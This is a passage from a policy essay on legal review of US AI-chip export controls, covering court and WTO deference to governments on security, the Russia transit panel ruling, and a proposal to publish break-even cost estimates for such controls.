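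The railways also lost their argument about costs. Congress had told TSA to consider whether the costs of a "regulation" were excessive, but the court held that this requirement didn't apply to a "security directive". TSA did a break-even analysis when it proposed permanent rules, but the railways were already paying for many of the same precautions under orders that required no such analysis. If Congress wants BIS to compare costs and benefits before requiring a chip-level control, it should apply that requirement to emergency orders and licence conditions as well as formal rules.

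### The Russia transit ruling and trade law

Countries affected by a control might also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on trade in goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances. For decades the United States maintained that only the member invoking this exception could judge whether it applied.

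A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods that crossed Russia by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel instead divided the question into four parts:

1. Does one of the listed circumstances exist, such as a war or another emergency in international relations? The panel decides this on the facts.
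2. What are the member's essential security interests? The member decides, but it must act in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine.
3. Is there a plausible connection between the measure and those interests? The panel checks this, but only rules out measures that are implausible.
4. Is the measure necessary? The member decides for itself.

Russia won even though it gave little explanation and described the emergency partly as a "hypothetical" situation. The panel accepted this because the conflict with Ukraine was so close to war that Russia's interests were obvious. It added that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more specific a government must be about the interests it is protecting.

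That could matter for chips, because China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about US chip restrictions and, as Vipra notes, accused Washington of using security controls to keep its commercial lead in technology. Rivalry over AI is far from armed conflict, so the United States would have to explain itself more fully than Russia did if it cited an emergency to justify its controls. It might do better to cite another listed circumstance, which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military. That would fit a limit on sales to a Chinese army laboratory much better than a location check on a commercial data centre in Malaysia.

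A control could pass the WTO test and still be a bad idea, because the panel lets the government decide whether the control is necessary and doesn't compare costs with benefits. But a government can fail the test if it relabels a trade interest as a security one. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium in four cases. Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, writes that the rulings' main effect was to reject "unfettered discretion" to invoke security.

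The United States kept the tariffs, and a spokesman said that it "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *U.S. Loses Cases on Section 232 Tariffs, USMCA Auto Rules*). Because Washington blocked new appointments, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a ruling that is appealed never takes effect. The United States has appealed every ruling it lost on the security exception, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. In February 2026 it also appealed a ruling on clean-energy tax credits (South Centre, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, 2026). A foreign buyer of AI chips can therefore expect very little practical help from trade law.

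### When deference makes sense

It is reasonable to defer to governments on security because judges and trade panels don't run intelligence agencies, and a court that blocked a measure by mistake might not be able to undo the harm. Publishing the evidence for a measure could reveal an informant or show smugglers which routes investigators are watching. Voters can also remove a government that misjudges a threat, but not a trade panel.

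These are good reasons to trust officials about p, and to some extent about r. They are much weaker reasons to trust officials about the other side of the formula, because intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of what a control would cost a cloud company, and chip engineers outside government may know more about sabotage. They also don't justify trusting officials about their own motives, given that the US government has taken a share of the revenue from chip sales it had restricted on security grounds.

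Secret estimates of p can also be badly wrong. Mueller and Stewart recall that after the 2001 attacks, US intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the United States. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells.

Break-even analysis could keep the secret part small. BIS could publish its estimates of C, L and q × M along with the break-even probability, and show the intelligence behind its estimate of p only to people with security clearance, such as members of the congressional intelligence committees. Those people would have to say in public only whether the evidence supported a probability above, say, 2%. Some of the test results behind r would probably have to stay secret too, because they would show smugglers how to beat the control.
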